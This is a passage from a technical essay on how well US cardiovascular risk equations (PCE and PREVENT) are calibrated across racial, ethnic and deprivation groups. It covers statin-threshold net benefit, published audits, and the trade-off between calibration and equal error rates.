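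Comparing net benefit at b with calibrated net benefit, which uses the corrected threshold g⁻¹(b), gives the cost of using a miscalibrated score without adjusting the threshold. These are the results for the invented groups, with r at 27.5% and both the threshold and the break-even risk at 7.5%:

| Group | Net benefit per 10,000 people | Calibrated net benefit per 10,000 | Cost of miscalibration |
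|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.2 | 61.2 | 0 |
| B | 112.5 | 120.7 | 8.2 |
| C | 44.1 | 44.1 | 0 |

Group B has the worst calibration but the highest net benefit, because its members have more events to prevent. An auditor who compared net benefit between groups would wrongly conclude that the score serves group B best, so the useful comparison is between the two columns for the same group. Group C is miscalibrated but loses no net benefit, because its corrected threshold is a score of 6.9% and nobody in this example scores between 6.9% and 7.5%.

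All these figures depend on b, the break-even risk. Pfohl and colleagues followed the usual practice of setting it equal to the guideline threshold, which assumes that the panel chose the best threshold. A break-even risk of 7.5% implies that treating 100 people for ten years does as much harm as about two heart attacks or strokes. Pfohl and colleagues also ran the analysis at 20%, which implies harm equivalent to 5.5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 people treated. That much harm is hard to believe of a moderate-intensity statin, whose main measured harm is one case of diabetes per 100 people.

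### The cost of underestimation in group B

The loss of 8.2 in group B comes entirely from the 2,500 in every 10,000 members who have a score of 6% but a true risk of 8.7%. A correct score would place them above the 7.5% treatment threshold, but their actual score leaves them untreated.

About 217 of these 2,500 people will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A statin that cuts risk by 27.5% would prevent about 60 of those events. If 7.5% is the true break-even risk, treating them all would also do harm equal to about 52 events, so the net gain is about 8 events.

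The result changes if the break-even risk is different. The table compares group B's 2,500 patients with 2,500 others who receive a statin because their score is 9%, although their true risk is only 6%. The treatment threshold is 7.5% throughout, and results are in event-equivalents, which are events adjusted for the harms of treatment.

| True break-even risk | Underestimated (score 6%, risk 8.7%), untreated | Overestimated (score 9%, risk 6%), treated |
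|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 43 lost | 24 gained |
| 7.5% | 8 lost | 10 lost |
| 10% | 9 gained | 28 lost |

If the break-even risk, above which a statin is worth taking, is 2.5%, overestimating risk helps these patients because doctors then treat people whom the threshold would wrongly exclude. Underestimating it does five times as much harm as it would if the break-even risk were 7.5%. If the break-even risk is 10%, underestimation helps them instead.

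With a break-even risk of 2.5%, group B also has 4,000 people with a score of 3% who would benefit from treatment, since their true risk is 4.4%. Leaving them untreated loses about 21 event-equivalents, but this loss is due to the 7.5% treatment threshold, because even a perfectly calibrated score would place them below it.

In practice, treatment would prevent fewer than 60 events, because many people who qualify for a statin do not take one. Diao, Shi and colleagues estimate in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* that only 40.5% of US adults for whom the guidelines recommend a statin for primary prevention take one. At that rate, treatment guided by a correct score would prevent about 24 events among the 2,500.

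### Why small errors cost little at the best threshold

Suppose a score understates everyone's risk by δ near the threshold, and the threshold equals the break-even risk. The people who wrongly miss treatment are those whose true risk is between b and b + δ. If f is the share of the population per unit of risk in this range, their share of the population is f × δ. Someone at the bottom of the range loses nothing by going untreated, and someone at the top loses r × δ, so the average loss is half of that. Multiplying the two gives

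loss = ½ × r × f × δ²

Doubling the error doubles both the number of people affected and the average loss for each of them, so the total loss quadruples. Overestimating risk by δ causes the same total loss, because it leads to treatment for people whose risk is just below break-even.

If the threshold t is higher than the break-even risk, each person who misses treatment also loses r × (t − b), even if their risk is only just above the threshold. The total loss from underestimation is then

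loss = r × f × [(t − b) × δ + ½ × δ²]

For small errors, the first term is much larger, and it grows in proportion to δ. The table applies both formulas to 10,000 people with a threshold of 7.5%, assuming 250 of them fall within each percentage point of risk.

| Error | People whose treatment changes | Either direction, b = 7.5% | Underestimation, b = 2.5% | Overestimation, b = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
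| 1 point | 250 | 0.3 lost | 3.8 lost | 3.1 gained |
| 2 points | 500 | 1.4 lost | 8.3 lost | 5.5 gained |
| 4 points | 1,000 | 5.5 lost | 19.3 lost | 8.3 gained |

A one-point underestimate costs 11 times as much when the break-even risk is 2.5% as when it is 7.5%.

The same pattern appears in real data on diabetes screening. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey of about 18,000 US adults to compare two models of diabetes risk, one with race and ethnicity and one without. The model without them was badly miscalibrated. Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had an actual risk of about 2%.

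Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved outcomes very little. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients received the same recommendation with or without it. Most patients whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening made little difference. If a screening test costs $100 in money and inconvenience, adding race and ethnicity was worth about $1.50 per person overall and about $7.77 per Asian person. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), by the same researchers, extended the analysis to cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer.

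These findings apply to statins only if the treatment threshold is also the break-even risk. In the diabetes example, Coots and colleagues also considered a budget large enough to test only the riskiest half of Americans. This would raise the threshold to about 6%, while the break-even risk stayed at 1.5%. The better model's benefit to racial minorities then rose about tenfold. The old statin threshold may also have been above the break-even risk, since treatment started at 7.5% and the panel's figures implied a break-even risk near 3%.

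The 2026 threshold of 3% is much closer to the break-even risk, so a small error there should do less harm per person. HCPLive (2025) reports an estimate by Khan and colleagues that treatment prevents fewer than two events per 100 people whose PREVENT score is between 3% and 5%. But if a heart attack is much worse than a case of diabetes, the break-even risk is below 3% and underestimation is still the more harmful error.

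The choice of break-even risk also determines how to read national estimates. Diao and colleagues modelled what would happen if doctors switched from the PCE to PREVENT but kept the 7.5% threshold. About 14.3 million adults would lose eligibility for statins and 2.6 million for blood pressure drugs. They projected 107,000 extra heart attacks and strokes over ten years. They also assumed that statins cause diabetes in 1% of people who take them, which at current uptake implies about 58,000 fewer cases of diabetes.

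Diao and colleagues treated PREVENT scores as true risk, and the median score among people who would lose eligibility for statins was 5.3%. If the break-even risk is 3%, most of these people would be worse off without the drug. If it is 7.5%, most would be better off without it despite the extra heart attacks, because the harms of treatment would outweigh the benefits. The projected number of events does not show which break-even risk is correct.

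### Errors at 20%

At 20% risk, the choice is between a high-intensity and a moderate-intensity statin. On the 2013 figures, the high-intensity statin prevents an extra 15% of events and causes two more cases of diabetes per 100 people over ten years. If a case of diabetes counts as much as an ASCVD event, the extra benefit outweighs the extra harm above a risk of 0.02/0.15, or about 13%. On the 2026 figures, the assumed reductions are 35% for moderate intensity and 45% for high intensity, so the extra benefit is only 10% of events and the break-even risk is about 20%. The break-even risk would be lower if diabetes counted for less.

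In every 10,000 members of group B, 1,500 have a score of 15% and a true risk of 20.8%. If they take a moderate-intensity statin when a correct score would have led to a high-intensity one, they have about 30 fewer cases of diabetes but about 47 more events on the 2013 figures, or 31 more on the 2026 figures. The loss could therefore be substantial or close to zero, depending on how much more effective the high-intensity statin is and how bad diabetes is compared with a heart attack.

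Overestimation has a smaller effect in group C, where 500 people have a score of 25% and a true risk of 18.8%. The stronger drug causes 10 more cases of diabetes among them and prevents either 14 or 9 events, depending on which figures are right.

These calculations assume that everyone with a score below 20% takes a moderate-intensity statin. In a group whose risk is underestimated, some patients may decide that a 15% risk doesn't justify any drug. If all 1,500 people in group B took no statin, they would have about 140 more events than if they took a high-intensity one. Diao and colleagues estimated that replacing the PCE with PREVENT at the old thresholds would change the recommendation for 4.8 million US adults from high-intensity to moderate-intensity treatment. Errors at 20% can therefore affect many people, even though few have scores that high.

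### Reasons to care when the average loss is small

Miscalibration can lead to unequal treatment even when the net loss is small. At a threshold of 7.5%, two patients with a true risk of 9% can receive different advice. The patient in group A qualifies for a statin, but the patient in group B does not because their predicted risk is below the threshold. If 7.5% is the break-even risk, the patient in group B loses little on average. But the guideline still holds group B to a stricter standard, although the panel intended both patients to receive the same advice.

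Miscalibration also gives patients the wrong information. A doctor would tell a member of group B with a score of 6% that a statin prevents one event for every 61 people like them, when the real figure is one in 42. Some patients would accept the drug at one of these levels of benefit and refuse it at the other, so the wrong number could change their decision. Patients differ in how much they mind taking a daily pill, and therefore in the risk at which a statin is worthwhile to them. The score therefore needs to be accurate well away from the official threshold too.

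A small average loss can also add up to a large total. Among one million people with group B's scores and risks, about 6,000 more would have a heart attack or stroke over ten years than if everyone with a score of 6% took a statin. The net loss would be about 800 event-equivalents at a break-even risk of 7.5%, and about 4,300 at 2.5%. Statin guidelines apply to far larger populations. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) puts the number of newly eligible adults alone at nearly 25 million. Coots and colleagues also note that the benefits of a better model are much larger when added up over a population.

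### What doctors can correct

The 2,500 people in group B with a score of 6% fell in the 2018 guideline's borderline band. Guidelines recommend using discussions, risk-enhancing factors and calcium scans alongside the score, and these could help many of the 2,500. If half of them started a moderate-intensity statin, that would prevent about 30 of the 60 avoidable events.

A calcium scan can spare some patients unnecessary treatment when the risk score overstates their risk, and identify others who need treatment when it understates their risk. Under the 2026 guideline, as the medical publisher EBSCO summarises it, a patient with no calcium may be able to put off a statin, while any calcium generally favours starting one.

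But these steps rarely reach patients whom the score wrongly places in the lowest band. If PREVENT-ASCVD had group B's calibration curve, a patient with a true risk of 3.7% would score 2.5% and be placed in that band.

A test result also doesn't remove the original error unless it reflects the cause of that error. Suppose a scan doubles the odds of an event for a patient in group B with a score of 6%. The doctor would revise the estimate to 11.3%, but the true risk would have risen from 8.7% to 16.0%. The revised estimate exceeds the 7.5% treatment threshold but still understates the risk by almost five points. If the scan had detected the cause of group B's higher risk, such as plaque that the equation's inputs missed, more of the error would disappear.

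Some of the criteria could also hide differences between groups. Under the 2013 guideline, a calcium score counted as high if it was at least 300, or at or above the 75th percentile for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. If one ethnic group has more calcium at every age, its members need a higher score to reach the 75th percentile, even if the same score carries the same risk for everyone.

An auditor can check how much these steps help by comparing final treatment decisions with true risk in each group. If members of group B with a true risk of 9% start statins as often as members of group A with the same risk, doctors are making up for the error in the score. The auditor would also need records of who had a discussion, who had a scan and who declined treatment, because a group can have low statin use for reasons unrelated to calibration.

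## How well US risk equations are calibrated across groups

Groups A, B and C are fictional, but researchers have tested both US equations on millions of real patients. In most of the recent data, the PCE overestimate ASCVD risk in every racial and ethnic group. PREVENT's predictions are much closer to the observed rates on average, but it tends to overestimate risk in Asian adults and often underestimates it in Black adults and people in deprived areas.

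Nearly all of these audits report a group's average error, not its error at a treatment threshold. All ratios below are predicted risk divided by observed risk, so a value below 1 means the equation underestimates risk. Some audits report only a calibration slope, from a straight line fitted to observed risk against predicted risk. A slope above 1 suggests underestimation, and dividing 1 by the slope gives a rough ratio, as long as the line passes close to the origin.

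### The Pooled Cohort Equations

*Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* reports that the PCE were developed with data on 20,338 white and 4,288 African American participants, and that they overestimate risk in Asian and Hispanic people, as the original guideline had warned. In recent data, the overestimation extends well beyond these groups. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested the PCE and PREVENT in 559,241 Kaiser members in *Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*. The ratios of predicted to observed risk ranged from 1.80 to 2.18 for the PCE and from 0.85 to 1.36 for PREVENT.

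If the PCE predict twice as many events as occur, a score of 7.5% corresponds to a true risk of about 3.8%. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the PCE did better among Kaiser members who never took a statin, so some of this excess reflects statins that patients started during follow-up.

The PCE can also underestimate risk. Jeon-Slaughter and colleagues (2021) had found in earlier work that the equations underestimated ASCVD risk in women who used the veterans' health system, especially those under 40, an age group the equations were not built for. The PCE do not include deprivation, so two patients with the same test results get the same score whatever their neighbourhood.

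### PREVENT in Asian, Pacific Islander and Hispanic adults

In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers followed 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California for up to ten years from September 2009. The members were aged 30 to 79 and had no earlier ASCVD or heart failure, and 31,556 of them had a cardiovascular event. These are the ratios for total CVD:

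| Group | People | Base equation | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| All Asian | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Southeast Asian, except Vietnamese | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
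| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.07 |

The base PREVENT equation underestimated risk in white and Pacific Islander adults and overestimated it in Asian adults. Many datasets combine Asian and Pacific Islander people. Combining them here would have given a ratio of predicted to observed risk of about 1.15, because only 7% of the combined group were Pacific Islanders. An auditor would have concluded that PREVENT overestimates Pacific Islanders' risk, when it underestimates it by 14%.

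For ASCVD, the outcome that determines statin treatment, the base equation's ratio was 1.27 in Asian adults overall. It was 1.13 in Filipino, 1.30 in Vietnamese, 1.36 in Japanese, 1.49 in Chinese and 1.50 in Korean adults.

The full equation seems to work better for Asian adults because it lowered average predictions in every group by 14% to 25%. This brought the Asian ratio close to 1 but made the underestimation in white adults much worse. The gap between the two groups did not shrink, as the Asian ratio was 1.4 times the white ratio with the base equation and 1.5 times with the full equation.

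Missing tests may explain much of the drop. About three-quarters of the members had no haemoglobin A1c result and four-fifths had no urine albumin result, and the full equation applies a fixed adjustment when a test is missing. In Au and colleagues' data, 70% of Asian adults and 76% of white adults had no A1c result, which contradicts their suggestion that the equation affected the groups differently partly because more Asian adults lacked these tests. Predictions fell least in Filipino and Pacific Islander adults, who were the most likely to have an A1c result. Diabetes was also most common in these two groups, which could have kept their predictions higher.

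*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) examined 361,778 primary care patients at Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California. PREVENT overestimated total CVD risk in every Asian group, with ratios of predicted to observed risk from 1.23 in Japanese patients to 1.54 in Chinese patients. For ASCVD, the ratios in these two groups were 1.06 and 1.34. Predictions were closer to observed risk for Hispanic patients, with ratios from 1.06 to 1.19 for total CVD and from 0.99 to 1.25 for ASCVD. Among Hispanic groups, the ratios were highest for Puerto Rican patients, but only 44 of them had a cardiovascular event.

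Both audits found substantial overestimation in Chinese adults. Their results differed for Filipino and Indian adults. At Sutter, the total CVD ratios for both groups were at least 1.23, while at Kaiser they were 1.06 for Filipino adults and 1.08 for South Asian adults.

PREVENT predicted at least 23% more events than occurred in Asian Indian patients (a predicted-to-observed ratio of at least 1.23). Yan and colleagues describe calibration for total CVD as best in this group among the Asian groups because its calibration slope was 0.99. But the slope can be near 1 even when an equation overestimates risk by about the same number of percentage points at every score.

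A comparison of Filipino and Mexican patients in the same study suggests that PREVENT's inputs miss something that affects risk. The two groups had similar average age, weight, cholesterol, blood pressure and kidney function, and similar rates of diabetes. Yet PREVENT predicted total CVD well in Mexican patients (slope 1.01) and overestimated it in Filipino patients (0.77). One difference was that 46% of Filipino patients had prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, compared with 35% of Mexican patients. PREVENT assigns a higher risk to patients treated with these drugs, so this difference could account for some of the overestimation.

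### PREVENT in Black adults

Sadiya Khan, who led the development of PREVENT, argues that the equations do not need race as an input. In Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025), Khan acknowledges concerns that omitting race could lead to underestimates of risk in people who face racism. Khan responds that racism affects cardiovascular risk factors such as high blood pressure and diabetes, which PREVENT already includes. If these factors adequately capture the effect of racism on risk, Black and white patients with the same score should have cardiovascular events at about the same rate.

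Khan also co-authored the largest US test of this claim, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025), which applied the equations to 2,500,291 veterans, 94% of them men. The slopes were 1.09 for total CVD and 1.15 for ASCVD, compared with 0.51 for the PCE. Mathew and colleagues describe the slopes as similar across racial and ethnic groups, "with some variability". Harris and colleagues highlight that variability because the total CVD slope in Black veterans was 1.29.

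The widest gap is in young adults. In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues studied 161,202 Kaiser members aged 30 to 39. For total CVD, the base equation's ratio was 0.54 in Black members, 0.96 in both white members and Asian and Pacific Islander members, and 1.07 in Hispanic members. The table compares results for Black adults across the three studies. Its figures for veterans and Sutter patients are rough ratios calculated from slopes.

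| Study | Outcome | Black adults | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues, veterans | Total CVD | 0.78 | 0.92 (all veterans) |
| Yan and colleagues, Sutter patients | Total CVD | 0.86 | 0.85 (white) |
| Yan and colleagues, Sutter patients | ASCVD | 0.83 | 0.93 (white) |
| Gauen and colleagues, Kaiser members aged 30 to 39 | Total CVD | 0.54 | 0.96 (white) |
| Gauen and colleagues, Kaiser members aged 30 to 39 | ASCVD | 0.52 | 0.95 (white) |

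At Sutter, PREVENT underestimated total CVD risk about equally in Black and white patients, but it underestimated ASCVD risk more in Black patients. These results are based on 12,134 Black patients, far fewer than in the veterans' data.

Gauen and colleagues tested for unfair calibration in two steps. They first used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to compare predicted with observed risk within each group. The predictions failed the test for every group except Asian and Pacific Islander members, but the test is easy to fail in groups this large. They then compared the prediction errors between each pair of groups. The errors differed significantly in every pair that included Black members and in no others.

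PREVENT predicted a ten-year total CVD risk of about 1.1% for young Black adults, while their event rate implies about 2.0%, a difference of less than one percentage point. Few people in their thirties have scores near a treatment threshold. But if PREVENT underestimated ASCVD risk by the same ratio at every score, a young Black adult with a true risk of 3% would score only 1.6%, about half the level at which the 2026 guideline advises doctors to consider a statin.

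Deaths from other causes are too rare at this age to explain an error of nearly half. Statins started during follow-up cannot explain it either, because they lower the observed rate and would make the underestimation look smaller. Selection could matter more, because the researchers excluded three-quarters of the members aged 20 to 39 without earlier disease for having a measurement that was missing or outside PREVENT's range. Young adults who have had a cholesterol test may be less healthy than those who have not, and this difference may be larger in some groups.

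Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Khan's argument, because the equation already included each member's blood pressure, diabetes status, smoking, kidney function and medication. Something other than these factors must explain the higher event rate in Black members, unless hospitals recorded their events more completely.

### Deprivation and attempts to correct the gaps

Deprivation may account for some of the risk that PREVENT misses. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of five-year CVD risk in 406,230 patients at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, 26% of them Black. Harris and colleagues report that the ratios fell well below 1 in Black patients, people from the most deprived neighbourhoods, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for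 people on low incomes. They also cite Lewis and colleagues' study of All of Us, a national research cohort, as further evidence of poor calibration in disadvantaged groups.

Among young Kaiser members, adding PREVENT's zip code measure of deprivation changed the ratio for Black adults only from 0.54 to 0.55, although they lived in more deprived areas than white members. This suggests that deprivation explains little of the underestimation in Black adults. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator* likewise found that area deprivation made no meaningful difference in veterans with rheumatoid arthritis.

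Gauen and colleagues suggest that zip codes are too coarse, because people in the same area can differ widely in income, education and access to care. They cite an earlier study in which information about individual patients' social circumstances modestly improved calibration in Black and white participants.

A study of patients from several US health systems also found little benefit from social predictors. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) re-estimated PREVENT with and without these predictors in 554,675 adults. Most changes in calibration were small, and their direction varied between groups.

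Wang and colleagues conclude that PREVENT is fair across groups, but they report some large gaps in outcomes between groups. At the 95th percentile of predicted risk, the ten-year ASCVD rate was 10.3% in white adults and 6.6% in Asian adults. At the 25th percentile, it was 1.5% in people with public insurance and 0.7% in people with private insurance. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in scores, because the same within-group percentile can correspond to a higher score in one group than in another.

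Hong's and Mathew's teams both tried to correct the errors they found. At Duke, Hong and colleagues compared the published equations with a recalibrated version and with new models fitted to local patients. The changes barely affected discrimination and improved calibration only modestly. Harris and colleagues reported that adding race, social circumstances and their interactions made no material difference. That is surprising, because a model that includes race would normally match each racial group's average event rate in the data used to fit it. Refitting the equation to Duke's patients may already have removed most of the error that adding race could correct.

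Recalibration reduced the gap in Black veterans but did not close it. A single adjustment for all patients would have this effect, because it changes every group's ratio by the same factor. Raising all predictions by 9% would move the overall ratio from 0.92 to 1, but would move the ratio in Black veterans only from 0.78 to about 0.85.

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculated observed risk. Yan and colleagues appear to have compared ten-year predictions with the share of patients who had an event during follow-up, which averaged 8.1 years. The shorter period makes observed risk too low and the ratio of predicted to observed risk too high. For Hispanic patients, predicted total CVD risk was 5.8% and observed risk was 5.5%, a ratio of about 1.05. Their follow-up averaged 7.7 years, so at the same yearly rate about 7.1% would have had an event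 in ten years, and the ratio would be about 0.82. The same correction lowers the ratio for Chinese patients from 1.54 to about 1.3, close to Kaiser's 1.29.

The studies also defined events differently. Au and colleagues counted a heart attack or ischaemic stroke only if it was the main diagnosis at hospital discharge, whereas Yan and colleagues accepted a diagnosis code from any outpatient, emergency or hospital visit. The looser definition raises the observed event rate, which partly offsets the effect of short follow-up.

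Patients and record systems also differ. About 16% of the veterans had a cardiovascular event over a median of 5.8 years, compared with 6% of the Kaiser members over a median of ten. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) describes a study of 270,320 patients in which calibration varied across four health systems and by sociodemographic group. The researchers called for "local evaluation and calibration" of risk equations.

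*Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* found generally good performance across world regions in 6.4 million people, but an equation can perform well across a region and still be poorly calibrated for some groups within it. In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that PREVENT was better calibrated than the PCE in a sample representing 172.9 million Americans. However, the study counted only deaths, so it missed the many heart attacks and strokes that are not fatal.

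#### Missing measurements

PREVENT needs recent blood tests, which many patients don't have. Yan and colleagues excluded 45% of otherwise eligible patients because of missing data. At Duke, Hong and colleagues filled in missing values with the median for the patient's race and sex. When they analysed only patients with complete records, they found less underestimation of risk than in the full cohort.

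Replacing missing values with medians can itself lower the average predicted risk. Suppose two patients' real blood pressures would give them predicted risks of 4% and 12%, an average of 8%. If the median pressure were used for both instead, each might have a predicted risk of about 7%, because predicted risk rises faster at higher pressures.

This affects groups more if they are less likely to have complete records. In *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, Harris, Bilker and colleagues (2026) call for an additional equation that needs no laboratory tests, and note that calibration was worst in Medicaid patients and the most deprived patients.

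Missing smoking data may have affected the Kaiser results in a similar way. Au and colleagues had no smoking status for about 30% of members and treated them all as non-smokers. This lowers predictions most in groups where more people smoke, and recorded smoking was nearly twice as common in white as in Asian adults. Some of the underestimation in white adults could therefore come from the missing data and not from PREVENT.

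#### Deaths from other causes and statins

Au and colleagues used Kaplan-Meier estimates, which overstate observed rates when people die of other causes. This bias could have lowered the ratio more for white members, who were older than the Asian members, but the effect is probably small. If deaths from other causes were spread evenly over the decade, about a third of white members would have to die of them for the bias alone to turn a true ratio of 1 into 0.84. That is implausible in a group with an average age of 56.

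Kaplan-Meier estimates cannot explain the result in Black veterans, because Mathew and colleagues used cumulative incidence instead. The bias from Kaplan-Meier estimates should be smaller in the five-year Duke study than in a ten-year study, because fewer people die within five years.

Statins are also unlikely to explain most of the gap between Asian and white adults at Kaiser. If PREVENT were equally accurate for both groups without treatment and statins cut risk by 35%, more than 80% of Asian members would have to start a statin on the first day, and no white members at any point, for new prescriptions alone to raise the ratio from 0.84 to 1.18. Such a large difference in later prescribing is hard to believe, because 29% of Asian and 28% of white members were already taking a statin when the study began. A smaller difference could still explain a few points of the gap.

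These checks suggest that the difference between Asian and white adults is mostly real, but the exact ratio in either group depends heavily on the data and methods. The evidence that PREVENT underestimates risk more in Black adults is also fairly strong, since it comes from veterans, Duke patients and young Kaiser members, although total CVD slopes at Sutter were similar in Black and white patients. There is less evidence on differences by sex, because the main results from Kaiser and Sutter do not give calibration separately for women and men.

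### What the ratios imply at a treatment threshold

If a group's ratio were the same at every score, dividing a threshold by the ratio would give the true risk at that threshold. The table does this for ASCVD in Asian adults, using the Kaiser ratios for the base equation.

| Group | Ratio | True risk at 3% | True risk at 5% | True risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1.13 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
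| All Asian | 1.27 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| Chinese | 1.49 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 6.7% |

At the 5% threshold, where the 2026 guideline begins to recommend a statin, the TCE for Asian adults would be +1.1 points. By the panel's figures, the break-even risk for a moderate-intensity statin is about 3%, so Asian adults who score 5% would still benefit on average, but those who score 3% would not.

The threshold for blood pressure drugs is a total CVD score of 7.5%. The Kaiser ratios imply a true risk of 8.9% at that score in white adults, 8.7% in Pacific Islander adults and 6.4% in Asian adults. Among adults with stage 1 hypertension, white adults would therefore reach the threshold at a true risk 40% higher than Asian adults would.

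A constant ratio is a strong assumption, however. Gauen et al. and Au et al. studied the same health plan in the same period, but the total CVD ratio for white members was 0.96 among those in their thirties and 0.84 across all ages. PREVENT overestimated risk for Asian members across all ages, but the ratio for Asian and Pacific Islander members combined was 0.96 among those in their thirties. Scores rise steeply with age, so the ratio near a low threshold could differ considerably from the average.

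The average ratio also gives extra weight to people with high scores, who contribute the most predicted events. In the fictional group A, one-fifth of members have scores of 15% or more, and they account for 46% of predicted events.

The Sutter results for Asian Indian patients show how much the assumption can matter. Their observed total CVD rate was 2.3%. If their ratio of predicted to observed risk was 1.23, the lowest for any Asian group, their average predicted risk was 2.8%. At a score of 7.5%, a line through that point with the published slope of 0.99 gives a true risk of 6.9%, while dividing the score by the ratio gives 6.1%.

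Au and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both plot calibration by tenths of predicted risk in each group, but neither reports the event rate at a treatment threshold. Lee and colleagues report results by score band, but split them by statin use, not by race.

Gauen and colleagues come closest, with results for total CVD at cut-offs of 3.5%, 5% and 7.5%. They report the share of people above each cut-off who had an event, which ranged from 4% to 8% at 3.5% and from 6% to 18% at 7.5%. This share is an average over everyone above the cut-off, so it does not give the risk of someone exactly at it. Some of the other figures at these cut-offs look wrong. The published specificity, the share of people without an event who scored below the cut-off, is between 0.08 and 0.51, but with events this rare, the other published results imply a value above 0.9.

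The lack of threshold results matters for treatment. Hong's team advises health systems to check calibration in each subgroup before using PREVENT, "particularly when absolute risk thresholds guide treatment" (quoted in AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data*, 2026).

The Kaiser data probably include enough Asian adults to estimate the error at the 5% threshold directly for the group as a whole. If 5% to 6% of them score within half a percentage point of the threshold, as in the national survey of US adults, that is about 6,000 people. At least half of the whole cohort had ten years of follow-up, so the number of these people with known outcomes should exceed the 1,820 needed for an interval of ±1 percentage point. Only about 760 Chinese and 420 Pacific Islander members would be that close to the threshold, so estimates for them would have to use a fitted curve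 or combine data from several health systems.

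## Equal calibration compared with equal error rates

A score that is well calibrated in both Asian and Black adults would correct PREVENT's errors in these groups, but many fairness audits instead compare how often doctors who follow the score would treat people who never have an event, or fail to treat people who do. Equalised odds requires these error rates to be the same in every group. When event rates differ between groups, this requirement conflicts with calibration, and making the error rates equal usually means giving some patients inaccurate risk estimates.

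### Error rates in two calibrated groups

The true positive rate is the share of people with a later event whose score was above the treatment threshold, and the false positive rate is that share among people without a later event. The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate.

These rates can differ between groups even when the score is right for everyone. Group A from the earlier examples is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that another invented group, D, is too, but has more high-risk members:

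| Score and true risk | Group A, per 10,000 people | Group D, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 6% | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 9% | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 25% | 500 | 1,500 |

With a threshold of 7.5%, doctors would treat everyone who scores 9% or more. Without treatment, the outcomes would be:

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People who have an event | 755 | 1,110 |
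| Of these, above the threshold | 485 | 930 |
| True positive rate | 64% | 84% |
| People who stay free of events | 9,245 | 8,890 |
| Of these, above the threshold | 3,015 | 5,070 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 57% |

In both groups, everyone with a true risk above 7.5% qualifies for a statin and nobody else does. The auditing method *KAISEN* measures a breach of equalised odds as the larger of the two gaps between groups, which here is 24 percentage points. An auditor who relied on that figure would still conclude that the score was badly flawed.

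Error rates are also hard to estimate in small groups, because only people who have events count towards the true positive rate. A sample of 1,000 people from group A would include about 75 who have events, so the 95% interval for the true positive rate would be about ±11 points.

### Why the two standards conflict

The conflict became widely known through a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Critics of the analysis replied that COMPAS was well calibrated for both groups.

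In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered calibration within each group alongside two conditions that generalise equal error rates. The average score should be the same in every group among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal event rates.

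A little algebra shows why. Let p be a group's event rate, x the average score of people who stay free of events, and y the average score of people who have one. In a calibrated group, the mean score equals the event rate:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If a calibrated score gives two groups the same average predicted risk among patients who have events, and the same average among patients who don't, the groups must also have the same event rate. The only exception is a perfect score, which assigns a risk of 0 to every patient without an event and 1 to every patient with one. In group A, the average predicted risk is 7.2% among patients without events and 11.9% among patients with events, while in group D the averages are 10.5% and 15.8%.

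Neither exception applies to cardiovascular risk. No equation predicts events almost perfectly, and event rates in the insurance claims ranged from 7.9% in Asian women to 15.0% in Black men. Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the event rates are nearly equal.

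Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related result for decisions made at a threshold:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

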